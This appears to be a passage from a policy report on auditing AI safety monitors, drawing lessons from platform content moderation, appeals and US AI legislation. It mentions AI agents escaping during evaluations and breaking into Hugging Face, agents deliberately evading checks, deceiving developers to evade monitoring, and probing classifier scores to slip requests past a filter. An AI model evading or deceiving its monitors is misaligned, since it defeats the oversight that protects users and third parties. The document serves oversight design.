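Trujillo and colleagues could also compare the reports with a public EU database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. YouTube's report listed almost 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database contained only about 170,000. The comparison reveals a problem that a reader of either source alone would have missed, though it doesn't show which number is right. AI developers should likewise give auditors the individual records behind their totals. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) notes that the EU database lacks data on language.

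The Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the Act's most important innovations, because critics have long complained that transparency reports serve public relations more than accountability.

### Planted test cases

Random samples are a poor way to measure a monitor's miss rate when harmful actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 30,000 contains about three harmful actions. Even if the monitor caught all three, its miss rate could be as high as 63%, because a monitor with that miss rate would still catch all three about one time in 20. Reviewers would have to label about three million actions to find 300 harmful ones.

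So testers also need to plant harmful actions, as Apollo Research and OpenAI have done, and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches all of 300 planted actions, the same 3/*n* rule puts its miss rate below 1% for actions of that kind. The set should include both obvious and ambiguous actions, since auto mode missed far more of the ambiguous ones.

People who did not build the monitor should write the test cases and keep some of them secret, because developers will train on any they have seen. Some tests should also run without telling the staff who handle alerts. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. A test that ends when the alert appears would miss that failure to act, which was the most important one. Unannounced tests take up staff time and could distract from a real incident, so someone senior must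 be able to identify them as tests immediately.

Planted cases cover only misbehaviour that testers have imagined, so auditors should continue to label a random sample of unflagged work. The sample will give a poor estimate of the miss rate, but it may uncover a new kind of harm, and testers can then add cases of it to the planted set.

### Limits on scope

Developers can limit mission creep by publishing a register of what each monitor looks for. Each entry would give the reason for the rule, the people and products it covers, what happens after a flag, the latest test results and the person responsible. The entry for Claude Code's auto mode would include error rates for coding, but the entry for its use with email would have none, and customers could see that before relying on it for email.

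A company should retest a monitor before extending it to a new target, group of users or type of tool, and before making the consequences of a flag more severe. A false positive rate of 1% may be tolerable when a person reads each flag but not when the software closes accounts. After the change, the company should track what happens to flags and complaints. FRA lists this kind of tracking among its promising practices for platforms that change their own rules.

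Every rule and list entry should also expire on a set date unless someone renews it based on current evidence. Without expiry dates, lists tend to grow, as Meta's list of banned people and groups did.

Reviewing old entries would take relatively little staff time. If each of the roughly 408,000 distinct items in GIFCT's database expired after two years and a reviewer spent a minute on each, the reviews would take about 3,400 hours a year, or roughly two full-time jobs shared among 39 members. The main obstacle is that many members no longer have the original files. An AI developer could avoid this problem by storing the example and reasoning behind each new rule when adding it.

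But companies sometimes need a new rule before they can test it. Platforms had to block the Christchurch video within hours, and a company that discovers a new way to misuse its model is in a similar position. It should be able to add an emergency rule at once and have it expire after, say, 30 days unless tests support it. Expiry can be dangerous if a busy team forgets to renew a rule against biological weapons, so for catastrophic risks, a missed renewal should alert senior management and leave the rule in force.

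### Notice and reasons

Under the Santa Clara Principles, a notice should identify the content, the specific rule and how the company found the content. It should remain available even if the company closes the user's account. An AI monitor's notice should also quote the request or action that caused the flag. An explanation written by a language model may sound convincing without matching the real cause, so it can't replace these details.

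Such notices take little extra work to send, because the monitor has to record most of this information anyway. They will lead to more complaints, but those complaints help the company find errors.

Security is a better reason for withholding some details, especially the classifier's score. Attackers who could see the score could change a request word by word and check whether each edit lowered it. They can already see when a monitor blocks them, so naming the published rule behind the block gives them little extra help. A company can therefore publish its rules and error rates while sharing scores, thresholds and detection features only with auditors.

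The Santa Clara Principles also let companies make exceptions to notice, such as for spam or malware, if they publish those exceptions. An AI developer might similarly delay a notice while it investigates a suspected attacker. It should then set a date for sending the notice and let an outside auditor see how many notices it has delayed. Silently weakening answers, as Anthropic first planned to do for AI development, is harder to justify than delaying a notice.

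With AI agents, the user affected by a block is separate from the agent being monitored, so a developer can explain the block to the user without explaining it to the agent. Claude Code also gives the agent the reason, which is sensible if the agent is merely overeager. A developer who suspects that an agent is deliberately evading checks can give the user the full reason and tell the agent only that it may not proceed.

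### Appeals that correct the cause

The Santa Clara Principles call for appeals to be reviewed by someone who is independent and knows the relevant language and culture. For an AI monitor, this could mean having a biologist review an appeal about a biology request. The software that made the original decision should not decide the appeal, and a newer version should not decide it without human review, because language models often make the same mistakes.

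Each appeal also needs a deadline, and the company must decide in advance what happens if it misses that deadline. Platforms that close unreviewed appeals and leave the posts down benefit from being slow. When time runs out, the company should reverse the block if the decision was low-risk and pass the case to a senior reviewer if the subject is dangerous.

After a successful appeal, the company should also look for other decisions based on the same error. With the Colombian police cartoon, Meta restored individual posts but left the faulty entry in place. To prevent this, a company has to record which rule, list entry and model version produced each decision. If an appeal reveals a bad entry, staff can suspend it and reopen every case that depended on it. If the error came from a classifier, they can correct the model and rerun it on past flags, but only if the company has kept the flagged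 material. They should then undo the lasting effects of any decisions the corrected model reverses, such as account penalties or charges for blocked requests.

If one successful appeal leads to bulk correction of similar decisions, an attacker who wins an appeal dishonestly could unlock many dangerous requests. The company can reduce this risk by basing the scope of the correction on why the appeal succeeded. If the monitor misread a harmless request, the correction should cover everyone who sent a similar one. If a virologist succeeded by proving where they work, the decision should apply only to that person, as with trusted access. Staff should also check a sample of the affected cases before releasing the rest.

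Reviewing every flag would be expensive. If a company flags a million requests a month and users appeal just 1% of them, it needs about 11 full-time reviewers at ten minutes per appeal. Most people who get a weaker model's answer to a quick question would rather rephrase the question than wait for a review. The Santa Clara Principles give priority to appeals against the most severe restrictions. AI developers could similarly guarantee an individual review for account closures, rejected applications for trusted access and repeated blocks on someone's work. They could use complaints about single flags to choose what to audit.

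People harmed by what a monitor misses also need a remedy. The Santa Clara Principles cover appeals against decisions to leave flagged content up. The equivalent for agents would be to let outsiders report what an agent did to them and have someone at the developer review it. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's user in any ordinary sense when the agents broke in, so an appeals system open only to account holders would not have helped it.

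### How far platforms followed the Santa Clara Principles

More platforms endorsed the first version of the Principles than followed it in full. *Who Has Your Back?*, by Crocker, Gebhart and colleagues, assessed 16 platforms in 2019 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had helped to write the Principles. Twelve platforms publicly supported them and 11 let users appeal against removals and suspensions, but only four promised adequate notice, and only Reddit published how many appeals it received. Users on several platforms could therefore appeal against a decision but might never learn that it had been made.

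*How transparent are transparency reports?* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2023) checked 13 reports from ten large companies against the more demanding 2021 version. No report fully met the standard on the number of appeals or their results, and none gave the results of appeals against automated flags. Only Meta and GitHub gave data on posts they had restored without an appeal, and Meta did so only for some rules. The companies reported much more fully on governments' requests than on their own moderation decisions.

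This comparison is a little harsh, because many of the reports came out before companies could adjust to the new version, whose standards were meant to be ambitious. But the gap did not close afterwards. EFF wrote in 2026 that, according to researchers in the Arab world, ways to correct wrongful removals had "all but collapsed". It now recommends that companies regularly audit for bias, especially in conflict zones and less widely used languages, and that they audit their outside vendors too.

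AI developers could endorse similar principles just as easily. The EU reports at least give outsiders figures to compare and a legal duty to cite when a company leaves something out. Voluntary standards are still useful as a draft of what a law should require.

### State laws and the White House accord

American law on advanced AI has so far focused on safety plans and incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, as in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both laws also define critical safety incidents to include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 federal discussion draft, left such deception out of its definition.

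The state provision is valuable because it covers deception, the failure on which content filtering offers the least guidance. But a developer can report only the deception it discovers, so a developer with a poor monitor may report none. Incident reports also omit harmless work that a monitor wrongly blocked.

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the results. In December the companies agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical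 controls. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first committee meeting by then.

These auditors could carry out error audits like those described here, but nothing yet commits them to do so. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that they have no deadline for finishing their work. The "key areas" that the controls must monitor are also not fully defined, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Until someone defines them, a company could satisfy its auditor by monitoring only its ordinary coding work and not its evaluations, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped.

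### Proposals for outside evaluators

Bills in Congress would require outside checks. A 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The draft Great American AI Act would instead have government-licensed private verification organisations audit developers twice a year, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. In July 2026 the draft's main provisions on advanced AI became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

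*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model and, like FRONTIER, would use independent verifiers. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. It would also let the government require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". None of the three had become law by early December.

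Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can audit a monitor much better than outsiders who receive a data set prepared by the company, because outsiders can't tell whether it leaves out the riskiest work. Evaluators with direct access can sample from everything the agents did and plant test cases without warning the staff who handle alerts. The law should explicitly give evaluators the job of auditing monitors as well as testing models, because a model could pass every test before release while its monitor missed most of what the model did wrong afterwards.

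Who pays the evaluators also matters. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that the bill would let companies pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the company. The regulator could solve this by choosing the evaluator and charging the company a fee.

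The government could also conduct the audits itself, since there are only about five leading laboratories to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors. It also warns that checks before release will be weak if the government agency can't keep up with new models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups leave open who should conduct the audits, but insist that they be mandatory and independent.

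Evaluators may also arrive late, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Anthropic released three versions of Fable 5 in about five months of 2026, so a monitor audited under the Act would probably be several generations newer than any that companies use now. Any audits of earlier monitors would be voluntary for developers.
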